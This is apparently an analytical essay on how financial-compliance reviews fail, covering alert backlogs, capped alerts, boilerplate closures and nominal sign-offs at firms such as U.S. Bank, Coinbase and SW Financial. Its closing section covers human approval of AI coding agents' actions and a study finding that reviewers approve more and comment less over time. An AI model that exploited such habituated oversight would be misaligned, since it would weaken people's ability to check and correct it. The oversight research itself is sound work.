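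The case of Regal Securities, an Illinois brokerage, suggests that overload may not explain all of these failures. In July 2017 a branch manager wanted to bring back a customer whose account Regal had once closed. The compliance department recommended against it because of the customer's earlier trading and problems with margin calls (demands for more money to back borrowed funds). The trading desk also raised a concern, but Regal opened the account anyway. It then assigned the branch manager and another representative on the account to review the customer's alerts.

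Nasdaq's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent* (2023) reports about 1,600 alerts on this customer for possible "marking the close", which means trading just before the market closes to move the final price. About 40 more concerned wash trades. The alerts arrived over 17 months, at four or five per trading day. Both reviewers were registered principals, which formally qualified them to supervise, and both had assured the firm that they would monitor the account.

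Regal could show that a review had taken place in only a few instances. Compliance forwarded the alerts but never followed up, and neither representative escalated anything to compliance. Regal's records could show that each alert had reached the right inbox, but they contained almost nothing about what happened next.

Regal escalated none of the 1,640 alerts. That alone doesn't prove that nobody looked at them, but it is hard to believe they were all harmless. Nine days after the customer began trading, an executive warned that the account might have to close because of the same pattern. The customer kept trading until January 2019, when Regal stopped him for failing to meet margin calls.

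Regal's procedures, like those of the other firms, did not explain how to review an alert. But that seems a poor excuse, because its two principals had only a handful of alerts a day, from one customer they had been warned about. The more likely problem is that the firm gave the reviews to the manager who had wanted the customer, and nobody independent checked on him. Regal paid $100,000.

### When closing alerts together is reasonable

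Firms can fairly answer some of this criticism by pointing out that alerts are meant to be oversensitive and that compliance staff expect many of them to be false positives. None of the settlements gives the share of closed alerts that involved real manipulation, so nearly all of Velocity's 147,000 closures may have been right.

Barrentine argues that FINRA can always second-guess a firm's settings, because broad ones give staff too many false positives and narrow ones miss manipulation. The two sister brokerages in his article had set their software too narrowly, to look only for trades within the same account that matched in volume and price and happened simultaneously or within a short window, such as ten seconds. They paid $3 million for this and for the alerts they never reviewed. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026) describes a similar fault at Great Point Capital, a Chicago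 firm whose narrow settings for spoofing and layering alerts excluded some potentially manipulative trading. A firm like Velocity therefore cannot solve the problem of too many alerts by narrowing its settings to what its staff can review, a practice the FFIEC manual warns banks against.

Barrentine describes the legal standard as "reasonableness rather than perfection" and thinks a firm can meet it through documentation. The firm should run the software with different settings, record how the number of false positives changes, and write down why it chose its settings. It should repeat this periodically, especially if its customers change or it sees manipulation that the software missed.

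The same approach could justify closing a whole class of alerts together. Suppose Reyes's firm gets a wash-trade alert whenever the same outside brokerage appears on both sides of a trade. Reyes picks 300 of these alerts at random, traces the customers behind each and finds that buyer and seller were unrelated every time. If a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1% here. In a class as large as Velocity's 147,000 closures, a 1% limit would still allow for up to 1,470 suspicious alerts. A sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 147 alerts. The calculation also assumes that Reyes would recognise a wash trade, so an untrained reviewer's sample would prove little.

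To rely on that sample later, the firm would have to keep the 300 alerts, Reyes's notes on them, and a definition of the class precise enough for someone else to check which alerts belong in it. Weller would have to approve the policy before anyone used it and record why the remaining risk was acceptable. He would also have to keep sampling the closed alerts, since customers change, and keep a running total for each customer so that 128,000 alerts from one source would not go unnoticed. A firm in SpeedTrader's position couldn't do any of this for wash trades until it had recorded who placed each order. With that information, one careful review could have settled all 42 of its alerts from June 2018.

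The disposition would also have to be accurate about how the alert was closed. An inspector can test an entry such as "Closed under the policy of 3 March, not individually examined" against the policy and the sample. Recording the same alert as "Reviewed by D. Reyes" would be false, even if the alert was harmless.

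## How do banks fall behind on money-laundering alerts, and how is the shortfall hidden?

Banks and payment companies can also have more alerts, mostly about money laundering, than their staff can examine. Some have let unreviewed alerts pile up. Others have set their software to raise only as many alerts as staff could handle, and at some, analysts have closed alerts within minutes, giving a stock reason. An inspector can find a backlog by counting open alerts, but capping alerts or closing them hastily hides the shortfall because the queue looks finished.

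### Alerts left open

Block runs Cash App, a payment service with about 54 million active accounts a month. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with New York State's financial regulator, Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would produce, and it had installed new monitoring tools that raised more alerts, as Velocity later did.

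Under Block's procedures, analysts had 60 days from an alert to review it and record whether they recommended filing a SAR. But between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before anyone started a case investigation. When Block did file a SAR, it did so an average of 129 days after the alert, and sometimes more than a year after. Customers could keep moving money in the meantime. Block paid a $40 million penalty.

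USAA Federal Savings Bank, which mainly serves US military families, had about 90,000 unreviewed alerts and 6,900 unreviewed cases at the end of 2021, according to FinCEN's 2022 order against it. The cases may have mattered more, because a case is the fuller investigation that usually follows when an alert looks serious.

An open backlog is easy for a regulator to prove, which gives managers a strong reason to get rid of it quickly.

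### How Coinbase cleared its backlog

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by the end of 2021, many of them months old. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) attributes this largely to growth the company had not planned for and a lack of compliance staff. Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level.

Coinbase told the regulator it would clear the backlog by the end of February 2022, and hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" it. In April it reported that the backlog was resolved.

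Coinbase's own quality reviewers had already found serious problems in March. In May, Coinbase hired an audit firm to sample the work of three contractors that had cleared about 73,000 alerts between them. One had cleared about 41,000, so the contractors were evidently companies. More than half of the sampled alerts failed the check. Of 186 sampled alerts of one type that one contractor had cleared, 96% failed.

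Coinbase decided to review all of that contractor's roughly 11,000 alerts again. It later decided to review the 41,000 again too, because 73% of a sample of one type had failed. NYDFS mentions no second review of the remaining 21,000. The regulator learned of the problems only in July, about three months after Coinbase reported that the backlog was resolved.

The contractors probably failed more from lack of training than from lack of time. If 1,000 people shared 100,000 alerts over three months, each had fewer than two per working day. The real load was probably higher, because new alerts kept arriving and some contractors may not have worked the whole three months, but even ten times as many alerts would have left about half an hour for each. Coinbase had not designed its training for so many people and did not properly track who attended. The contractor companies did not always check quality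 to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks.

An alert may have failed the quality check only because the reviewer's notes were poor, and NYDFS did not say how many of the failed alerts should have led to a SAR. It did find that the backlog included examples of possible money laundering, potential drug trafficking and suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material. Coinbase paid $50 million and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

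### Alerts that never existed

A bank can avoid a backlog by setting its software to raise fewer alerts. Wachovia, a large bank that became part of Wells Fargo at the end of 2008, did this in its correspondent business, which moved money for foreign banks and currency exchangers. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), the bank routinely adjusted its system so that this business produced about 300 alerts a month, the number the available staff could handle. FinCEN found little record that anyone had analysed whether that number suited the risk.

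The business handled more than six million wire transfers a month, but a system dedicated to those wires sometimes raised as few as 80 alerts. Each alert covered a whole foreign bank's activity, averaging 1,400 transactions and reaching as many as 30,000. Even at one second per transaction, the average alert would take 23 minutes to review and the largest more than eight hours, so the alerts that Wachovia did raise were also hard to review properly.

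The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, similarly faulted Wachovia for "placing too much emphasis on staffing considerations" when it set its alerts (OCC, 2010).

After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of alerts began to fluctuate and sometimes exceeded 500 a month. If the old level was 300, the cap had kept a couple of hundred alerts a month from being reviewed, which a few more staff might have handled. But the uncapped number could have been much higher in earlier years, before Wachovia left the international bulk cash business.

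U.S. Bank capped its alerts from at least 2009 until July 2014. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) explains that the bank ran 22 detection rules and put fixed limits on the six that raised the most alerts. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts the bank worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and added, "This is a risk item." For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. The Justice Department counted 32 when the bank had more than $340 billion in assets.

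Another setting blocked repeat alerts. If an account had set off an alert in the past 90 days, rules with this setting raised no new one, however suspicious the activity looked and whatever the first review had found. If Reyes's firm had used such a setting when she closed the alert on Hale's account on 14 March, those rules would have raised no new alert on it until the middle of June, even if $200,000 had arrived from abroad in April. In 2013, a limited review of three of U.S. Bank's rules found that the 90-day setting had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

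To find out what the caps were missing, the bank's investigators began in 2007 to sample activity just below the cut-off and examine it as if it had set off an alert. In November 2011 the bank's AML staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests had resulted in a SAR. The bank could have defended the caps if almost none had.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that the bank would review more alerts. Instead, the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the tests kept revealing a problem it had not fixed. Around 2014, an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the thresholds in the previous year and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%).

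### Why a capped queue looks fully reviewed

A cap on alerts can hide a shortfall even when every sign-off is honest. Suppose 1,000 accounts at Reyes's firm match a rule in March, but the firm has set the software to raise only 100 alerts. Reyes spends half an hour on each, escalates a dozen, and Weller carefully checks her work. The log contains 100 alerts and 100 reviews, with no backlog and no entry for the other 900 accounts. An inspector could check how long Reyes took, which documents she opened and how often she escalated, and find nothing wrong.

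The inspector would need to know how many accounts matched the rule before the cap, who chose the cap, and why. The monthly totals may also suggest that there is a cap. The number of alerts should rise and fall with customers' activity, so if it hardly changes while the business does, staffing may determine it. Wachovia's total stayed at about 300 a month until the bank removed its caps. A fluctuating total is only weak evidence that there is no cap, because a bank that wanted to hide one could vary it from month to month.

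A threshold can be proper even if suspicious transactions sometimes fall below it, but the bank must be able to justify the level it chose. Block used information from two vendors to spot Bitcoin payments to wallets (the addresses that hold the currency) with links to terrorism. For one vendor, its system raised an alert only when more than 1% of the recipient wallet's exposure was to terrorism-connected wallets, and blocked the payment automatically only when the figure passed 10%. NYDFS objected that Block had no risk analysis to support an alert threshold above zero. U.S. Bank did have evidence about what fell below its threshold, and it was strong evidence against the caps.

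### How U.S. Bank kept the caps quiet

The OCC had warned U.S. Bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. FinCEN found that the bank took steps to avoid disclosing the caps. Compliance employees, largely on the chief compliance officer's instructions, did not tell the regulator about such weaknesses unless it asked a specific question. When the bank hired new AML managers in 2012, their predecessors assured them that the regulators were fully aware of the bank's monitoring practices.

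That December, the new AML officer also warned the chief compliance officer by email that the bank was not properly monitoring money transfers that people without accounts made at its branches. The chief compliance officer dismissed the concern and reprimanded him for putting it in an email. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps and the risk of missed SARs. The chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added positive information about the programme. In a memo that year, the AML officer described the programme as an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

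The bank also obtained a nominal approval of the monitoring system. The OCC had recommended that someone independent validate the software (test whether it worked as intended). Instead, the manager who ran the software wrote the validation and asked a colleague to acknowledge having reviewed it. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything.

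The colleague read the document and signed to say it made sense and he believed it was accurate. His signature may have been truthful, but the bank used it in place of an independent test. The manager told him that a regulator might eventually force the bank to hire outside auditors, which would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that until then "you are sufficient".

In February 2018 U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back criminal charges as long as the company meets certain conditions. FinCEN set a separate penalty of $185 million, of which $70 million was to go to the Treasury if the parent paid what it owed under the agreement. The OCC added $75 million. The parent admitted that the bank had wilfully failed to maintain an effective AML programme, and the bank admitted facts in a related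 settlement. Wachovia, by contrast, had settled with FinCEN without admitting or denying the findings.

In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. It cited the caps and the shortage of staff. His fine was 45 times Centeno's, though different authorities imposed the two penalties under different rules. FinCEN held LaFontaine responsible for failures in the system that decided what the bank would review, whereas Centeno had falsely recorded his own reviews.

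### Five minutes per alert

Analysts at Community Bank of Texas each went through about 100 alerts a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves about 4.8 minutes per alert, including the time to record the outcome.

That is more time than Velocity's staff had for each alert after its new software arrived, and it could be enough. If 90 of the 100 alerts were obviously harmless and took two minutes each, an analyst would have half an hour for each of the other ten. But an average doesn't show whether anyone divided the time that way. WBK Firm's *FINCEN and OCC Announce Civil Money Penalties Against Bank* reports that the bank's analysts gave the alerts too little time and attention because the bank had put too few resources into its programme. FinCEN fined the bank $8 million and the OCC fined it $1 million.

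The bank also exempted well-known customers and closed alerts because it had already filed a suspicious activity report on the customer. Both practices would have saved time. A banker who has known a customer for 20 years can often explain an odd payment, but the explanation has to fit that payment. An earlier report describes earlier transactions, and a customer the bank has already reported probably deserves a closer look at the new ones.

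U.S. Bank's 90-day setting automated much the same reasoning. When an analyst closes an alert because of an earlier report, an examiner can find the alert and challenge the reason, but U.S. Bank's software raised no alert for an examiner to find.

In 2008 a Wachovia unit cleared a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions by closing them once the bank had filed a currency transaction report. Banks routinely file that report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day, so filing it does not settle whether the customer's behaviour was suspicious.

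FinCEN reports that 30% of these alerts involved round sums, transactions of $9,000 or more, or transactions on consecutive days, each of which can be a sign of split deposits. A review of 100 of the alerts found that 85 showed signs of suspicious activity and should have been evaluated further. If those 100 were a random sample, the unit wrongly closed more than 4,000 alerts.

### What lookbacks find

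A lookback is a re-examination of past activity, often by outsiders, to find what a bank missed. If analysts may have closed alerts carelessly, reviewers can reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts, as Coinbase's audit firm did. But if the bank capped its alert queue, the missing alerts were never generated, so the bank has to search the raw transactions for activity that should have set them off.

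U.S. Bank carried out several lookbacks, each covering six months of past transactions. Together they examined 1.7 billion transactions in ordinary deposit accounts, plus 900,000 money transfers and cash transactions that the bank considered risky. The lookbacks produced more than 24,000 new alerts, and the bank filed 2,121 late suspicious activity reports covering more than $700 million. Of these reports, 1,528 came from the lookbacks on suppressed alerts.

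Wachovia's lookback covered 13 Mexican currency exchangers over almost three years. It led to more than 4,200 suspicious activity reports (SARs) on over $8 billion. The number of reports was equal to about 17% of all the SARs the bank filed in roughly the same period. The OCC gives a total of more than 4,300, probably because it also counted other high-risk foreign customers.

Smaller samples can give a rate of failure, but the rates in these cases measure different things.

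| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank's testing below its caps, year to November 2011 | Size not published | 50% on average led to a SAR |
| Consultant's review at U.S. Bank, about 2014 | 68 accounts below the limits | 38% had no reasonable explanation |
| Review of Wachovia's closed cash alerts, 2008 | 100 alerts | 85% needed further evaluation |
| Audit of one Coinbase contractor, 2022 | 186 alerts of one type | 96% failed a quality check |

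Only U.S. Bank's own tests traced the activity through to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Further evaluation might have cleared some of Wachovia's 85 alerts, and some of the failed Coinbase reviews might have reached the right conclusion.

A lookback can also count too few or too many missed reports. U.S. Bank's covered only part of the period in which the caps applied, so the true number was probably well above 2,121. Records may also be missing. When NYDFS asked Coinbase for data on how it had identified and reported suspicious activity in 2018 and 2019, the company could not give a meaningful answer because it had not tracked or kept the information. A lookback can count too many because a bank under investigation has good reason to file a SAR whenever it is in doubt, and a SAR records only a suspicion.

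Reports from a lookback are also less useful to the police than prompt ones. Wachovia reported some suspicious traveller's cheques three years after receiving them.

### The case for reviewing fewer alerts

Most alerts may not be worth much of an analyst's time. Even U.S. Bank's lookbacks, which searched for missed suspicious activity, produced only about one SAR for every 11 new alerts. A single SAR can cover several alerts, so the share that deserved a report may have been higher, but most of the alerts still seem to have been false positives.

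The rate in the tests just below the caps was much higher, at 50%. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of activity, but part of the difference may be that the transactions closest to the cut-off were the most suspicious ones left. If so, U.S. Bank would have gained a lot by reviewing the alerts just below the cut-off, and less and less from those further down. At some point, a bank could reasonably decide that more review wasn't worth the cost, but it has to keep testing below the cut-off to know where that point is.

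Paperwork also takes time away from examination. In its answers of October 2025, FinCEN confirmed that firms have no duty to document a decision not to file a SAR, which should help. At Community Bank of Texas, a two-minute note on each of 100 alerts would have taken three hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour day. Without those notes, an analyst could have spent about 70% more time looking at the transactions.

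If someone later questioned the closed alerts, a lookback team would have no recorded reasons for closing them to check, and would need to redo each review from the transactions.

FinCEN's answers also don't override a firm's own procedures. Block's procedures required analysts to document a recommendation whether or not they thought the company should file a SAR. New York has a separate rule for the banks and money transmitters it regulates, which NYDFS set out in the Coinbase order. Their monitoring programmes must include written protocols for how staff investigate alerts and document "the investigative and decision-making process". A firm in New York that stopped recording reasons because of FinCEN's answers might therefore still have to explain itself to the state.

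## When do a supervisor's initials or standard phrases fail as evidence?

A written reason for closing an alert, like a signature, can fail to show real supervision. In several cases, FINRA found that supervisors had failed even though they had probably looked at what they signed, unlike Centeno, who backdated his initials. These supervisors had received warnings and either did nothing or gave the same response every time.

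### Initials on a trade blotter

Christopher Cacace, the chief compliance officer of SW Financial, a small brokerage, reviewed and initialled the firm's trade blotter (its daily list of trades) every day. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Christopher Cacace* (2025), a panel decision after a contested hearing, mentions 18 blotters with his initials on the first page. He testified that he was checking for commissions above 2.5%, as the firm's owners had asked.

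The initials were therefore honest, but they covered only whether any single trade carried a high commission. Four of the firm's brokers were trading excessively, so often that the costs used up their customers' money. A daily list of high commissions could miss this because excessive trading builds up over months and each trade can carry an ordinary commission.

The panel counted the blotter reviews against Cacace, as evidence that he had helped the owners supervise the trading and so shared some responsibility for it. It did not accept them as proof that he had supervised anyone.

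Its finding that he had failed in that responsibility rested on another document, a monthly report from the clearing firm (the company that processed SW Financial's trades). The report listed accounts with many trades, high commissions and heavy losses. From May 2017 to November 2019 it flagged accounts belonging to 14 of the four brokers' customers a total of 66 times. One entry showed 20 trades and $13,000 in commissions in a single month, about 13% of the $100,826 in the account at the start of that month.

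Cacace wrote "Yes" beside that entry, meaning that he was to send the customer a letter asking them to sign a statement that they knew their account was actively traded. If the customer did not return the signed statement within ten business days, the firm would allow only sales in the account. The firm did nothing else about the brokers' trading in the flagged accounts.

A customer who had received a letter one month usually did not get another the next month. On one entry, Cacace crossed out "Yes" and wrote "no sent Sept. 2017". So an account that the clearing firm flagged two months in a row was less likely to get a response the second time, when the warning was more serious.

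### Warnings spread over several pages

FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Windsor Street Capital, L.P.* (2018) concerns a West Virginia couple in their eighties who had held shares in one bank for decades. In September 2014 they moved the shares, worth $197,289, to Windsor Street Capital, where two brokers handled the account in succession. Almost every month until June 2015, the broker in charge sold all the shares and soon bought most or all of them back. By the time the account closed, the couple had lost about $95,000, and the brokers had charged just over $100,000 in commissions.

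The firm relied on supervisors to spot such trading on the daily blotters, which gave the price and commission of each trade but no running totals. In December 2014 the broker charged 3.46% to sell the shares and 3.51% to buy them back six days later. The two commissions totaled 6.97%, which exceeded Windsor's 5% limit on charges when a customer sold one holding to pay for another. But a supervisor who looked at either day's blotter would have seen only a charge below 5%.

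The panel found two warning signs on the blotters: the trades were unusually large, and they recurred every month. The clearing firms' monthly exception reports also showed the losses, the commissions and how often the broker had turned over the account. Windsor did not specify how supervisors should conduct, document or follow up on their blotter reviews. Initials on every page would not have fixed this, because a supervisor who noticed the trades still had no required next step.

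When FINRA asked about the trading, Windsor's chief compliance officer repeated the broker's claim that the husband "liked playing the market", though he had never asked the husband. Phone records showed no calls to the husband before 18 of the second broker's 26 transactions. Windsor gave up its right to a hearing, so the panel decided the case on documents and written testimony, and fined the firm $500,000.

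A supervisor can also review all the documents and still fail to exercise reasonable judgement. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions March 2026* (2026) describes a supervisor, Twarogowski, who approved each of a series of speculative bond sales, totalling $443,000, after reviewing the application documents. FINRA found that he and his firm had not reasonably assessed whether the bonds suited the customers, particularly given how concentrated their investments were.

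### Nearly 10,000 alerts on one broker

Supervisors at larger firms answer alerts on a screen, and the software often lets them reuse a standard phrase. In April 2026 J.P. Morgan Securities settled with FINRA for $3.25 million over its supervision of one broker between January 2016 and April 2020.

The broker bought large positions in high-yield bonds and preferred stocks for his customers, often with borrowed money. The interest was meant to exceed the cost of borrowing. FINRA found that he recommended this strategy without reasonably considering each customer's profile, according to the order quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Slams J.P. Morgan Securities With $3.25M Fine Over Rep's Risky Strategy* (2026). Some customers were elderly, and some had never borrowed to invest. When markets fell in March 2020, lenders demanded more money and many customers had to sell at steep losses.

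FINRA's summary refers to "thousands of supervisory alerts" on his customers. Nicholson, in *FINRA Fines J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25M Over Supervisory Failures*, puts the total at nearly 10,000. More than 2,500 of these were for over-concentration, meaning too much of an account was in one kind of investment. Supervisors closed many of the alerts with boilerplate, without reviewing the individual customer.

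That was about nine alerts per trading day. The supervisors probably had other brokers to watch, so their total workload is unclear. But the alerts were repeatedly about the same broker, and one proper look at his strategy would have helped answer thousands of them.

The supervisors could not have answered all of them that way, though. A standard phrase might accurately describe the strategy, which was much the same in every account, but it could not show whether the strategy suited a retired customer with moderate risk tolerance. The broker had ignored the differences between his customers, and supervisors who gave a boilerplate answer made the same mistake.

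According to GRC Report's *JPMorgan Securities Hit With $3.25 Million FINRA Fine Over Supervision Lapses*, the firm's procedures called for contacting customers whose account activity did not seem to match their profile, but it often failed to do so. When staff raised concerns that the broker was trading without permission, the firm largely accepted his assurance that he had it, as Windsor had accepted its broker's word.

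Some of the firm's actions made matters worse. It changed dozens of customers' recorded risk tolerance from "moderate" to "aggressive" without checking with them. When the broker objected, it dropped plans to send them letters about their account activity. It also let him withhold written notices of margin calls. Customers therefore had less information that might have led them to tell the firm something was wrong.

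FINRA's case began with a customer's arbitration claim. By the time J.P. Morgan settled the case, it had paid customers more than $55 million, about 17 times the fine.

### 130 emails marked "compliant"

Great Point Capital, the Chicago firm that had set its spoofing alerts too narrowly, also failed to supervise a broker's emails. He sent more than a thousand to retail customers about private placements (investments sold without a public offering), and supervisors marked them all as "compliant". FINRA found that the emails contained misleading or exaggerated statements, and that dozens falsely described him as an investment banker.

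FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* does not name the firm but describes the same fine and conduct. It reports that the firm's email system flagged 130 of the messages and that supervisors passed every one. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations* dates the failure to between May 2019 and February 2022. The system therefore flagged about four emails a month from this broker, so the volume is unlikely to explain the failure.

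The false job title was also easy to check. Great Point could have looked up its own employee's FINRA registration and found that he lacked the one investment bankers need. Deciding whether a sales claim is exaggerated takes more judgement, so a careful supervisor might have passed some of the other emails in good faith, but good faith much less plausibly explains passing all 130.

The firm did nothing about the broker until a regulator's request prompted an internal investigation. It then let him resign. Like J.P. Morgan, the firm settled with FINRA.

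### Two tests to run on a log

FINRA's panels say that supervisors must investigate red flags and act reasonably on what they find. One can derive two more practical tests from the cases: a response has to fit the item it answers, and repeated warnings have to change what the supervisor does.

Suppose Weller, the supervisor at Reyes's firm, closed 600 over-concentration alerts on 40 customers last year. An auditor sorts them by the text of the note and finds that 480 have the same sentence, "Holdings consistent with client strategy". If the auditor could swap the notes on two customers' alerts without anyone noticing, the notes contain no information specific to either customer.

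The auditor should also see whether the facts changed while the sentence stayed the same. If one customer's largest holding grew from 30% of the account in January to 60% in June, and Weller gave the same answer throughout, he probably wasn't looking at the number. A note that mentioned the 60% and explained why the customer could bear the risk would be better evidence, and the auditor could check it.

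For the second test, the auditor lists each customer's alerts in date order beside any action Weller took. Phoning the customer, limiting borrowing or questioning the broker would count as a change. If a customer has 15 alerts and the list shows no change, the auditor should ask Weller why. Cacace's monthly reports would fail this test, because the owners never did more about the 66 flags than send another letter.

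When a note makes a factual claim, the auditor can check it against another record. "Broker confirmed client approval" is a claim about a phone call, and the phone company may have a record of it. FINRA's investigators used this method on Windsor's broker.

### Where the tests go wrong

Identical notes can follow real reviews, because many systems offer a menu of reasons. A careful supervisor with five choices will produce thousands of identical notes. Before drawing any conclusion from Weller's 480 notes, the auditor should find out whether Weller could have typed anything else, and review a random sample of the alerts again to see whether the sentence was true.

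A supervisor can also be right to repeat a response. The couple in West Virginia kept their bank shares for decades by choice. If their earlier broker's software had raised an over-concentration alert every month, a supervisor who had once confirmed their wishes could have correctly given the same answer for years. That answer would have become wrong in September 2014, when a new broker sold everything within a week. The auditor should look for alerts where the response stayed the same after the circumstances changed.

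The tests can also miss empty reviews. A supervisor who knows that auditors search for repeated text can vary the wording. A log may also record an action that only makes the alerts look less serious. J.P. Morgan, for example, changed customers' profiles from "moderate" to "aggressive" to fit the broker's trades, and a simple count of responses to alerts would have included that change.

### A compliance chief who could not stop the trading

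Cacace argued in his defence that he had never supervised the brokers and had no power over them, and that SW Financial's two owners, Thomas Diamante and Laurence Zelin, ran everything. Other former employees supported him. One broker testified that he needed an owner's approval for every trade. Cacace's predecessor, Donald Pollard, called the compliance post a "figure head".

SW Financial's written procedures named Cacace as the supervisor, and FINRA's investigator largely relied on them. But the firm had supplied conflicting versions. The one it called final was dated January 2018 and listed two qualifications that Cacace obtained only later that year, which suggests that someone edited it afterwards. Cacace had also filed forms with FINRA naming himself as supervisor. He testified that the owners ordered him to do this because they "didn't want their names on anything", and that Zelin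 threatened to fire him if he refused.

The panel decided that being named in a document was not enough to make someone a supervisor. SEC precedent requires a supervisor to have some "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the people concerned. Under FINRA's 2022 guidance, a chief compliance officer's role is advisory unless the firm gives that person supervisory duties, which it can do informally.

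FINRA's panel accepted that the owners had kept control of the four brokers. It still held that Cacace had "limited, shared" supervisory duties, because he had helped decide how the firm would respond to the monthly reports. Once he saw that the owners would not act, he had to do more. Under the precedents, that could mean resigning or going to the authorities. Within six months he was worried enough to look for another job, but he stayed for two years.

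The panel compared Cacace with Louis Trujillo, an administrative manager at another brokerage whose case reached the SEC in 1989. Trujillo also reviewed daily transactions without any power to discipline brokers. When his branch manager did little about one broker, Trujillo kept raising the matter at meetings and eventually told senior officers at headquarters. The SEC dismissed the case against him. Cacace had no one more senior to tell, since the people ignoring him owned the firm, so he could only leave or report them.

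Pollard had reported them to FINRA's local office in November 2017, bringing notes and documents. His visit had no effect on the examination then under way, and FINRA's enforcement staff did not ask for the memo of the meeting until late 2024, after they had charged Cacace. It seems harsh to fault Cacace for not taking a step that had achieved nothing for Pollard. But Cacace was still in the job and could have kept bringing FINRA new monthly reports that named the accounts, which would have been harder to overlook.

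The panel fined him $5,000, suspended him from supervisory roles for 30 business days and required him to requalify. FINRA's lawyers had asked for a $30,000 fine and a bar from all such roles. The suspension was to begin in December 2025 if the decision became final.

### Why supervision needs the power to act

A reviewer who cannot stop anything may still be useful, because he can find problems and report them to someone who can stop them. But his signature shows only that he looked. Anyone who finds it later will probably assume that he could have objected and that his objection would have counted. At SW Financial, Cacace's objections usually didn't count. He testified that he recommended firing four brokers, and the owners fired none of them. They also ignored his proposal to consider 16 brokers for closer supervision.

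Cacace's handwritten notes on the monthly reports happened to preserve some of this. On a report from February 2019, he had written "Yes" beside one customer, then crossed it out and written that he had already sent a letter for January. He testified that he had wanted to send another and that Zelin had told him not to. The panel believed him partly because the crossed-out "Yes" was still there. A database that stored only the final answer would have made it look as if he had decided on his own that no letter was necessary. A firm that wants its sign-offs to show real supervision should record both the reviewer's recommendation and the name of anyone who overruled it.

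### The objection to personal liability

Some would object that punishing individuals teaches them to write more without examining more. The Cacace decision gives this objection some support, because Cacace's memos to the owners and his notes on the reports helped persuade the panel to reject the heavier penalty. A compliance officer who read the decision might well start writing more memos, whether or not he examined the trades more closely.

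The memos did not clear him, however. The panel held him liable because he stayed on after his advice had failed, and more memos to Diamante would not have changed that. This kind of liability gives supervisors less reason to produce paperwork than a rule that requires only written evidence of review.

The more serious problem may be that the decision discourages compliance officers from giving their opinions. The panel found that Cacace shared in supervision because he joined the monthly discussions and made recommendations. If he had filed the reports without comment, FINRA would have had a weaker case that he was a supervisor. Still, a compliance officer whose firm had clearly given them supervisory duties could not escape liability by staying silent.

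None of these cases measures how the threat of liability changes the way people review. If Cacace's account is right, the owners of SW Financial put someone else's name on the forms because they feared being held responsible. FINRA expelled the firm in 2023 for failing to supervise its brokers. The same month, Diamante accepted a nine-month suspension and a $50,000 fine in a settlement that cited him for failures over private placements but not for the brokers' excessive trading.

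## How closely do people review what AI agents ask them to approve?

The supervisors in these brokerage cases signed off on other people's actions, while users of AI agents sign off on actions that software has taken or is about to take. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. Most of the research so far concerns coding agents, which write and run programs.

A person can sign off on an agent's work at two points, once before the agent takes an action and once after it finishes the task. Suppose Reyes asks an agent to repair a script, and the agent needs to delete a folder of old files. It first shows her a permission prompt with the command, which she allows or refuses. When the script works, the agent submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to change shared code. A colleague reads the pull request and approves it, requests changes, or only comments.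 The colleague sees only the result, which may show no trace of the command Reyes was asked to approve.

### Approving more code with fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) tested whether people review agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. They used public reviews of pull requests that five coding agents had submitted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, over about seven months of 2025. They included only the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests, which left 11,429 reviews.

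They then put each person's reviews in date order. Approvals rose from 27.9% of the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% of the last tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the other reviews in both tenths, the reviewer only commented.

The 14.5 points are the difference between the two extremes. Yu and colleagues also compared the earlier and later halves of each person's period and found that approval rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. In the later half, 52% of reviewers approved more often and 28% approved less often. The paper also reports the fall from 11.2% to 5.6% for this comparison of halves, which is probably a slip, because its ten groups average about 9% in the first half and 7% in the second.

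Inline comments, which reviewers attach to a particular line of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review grew about 3.5-fold, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent on the code. Yu and colleagues conclude that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that people spent less time inspecting them. They had no direct measure of inspection, so their conclusion about it rests on the comments.

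Comments are a doubtful measure of how carefully people review. Reviewers often comment to point out problems, so a careful reviewer would write less if the agents' code improved. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues interpret this as declining effort, but better code could also explain it.

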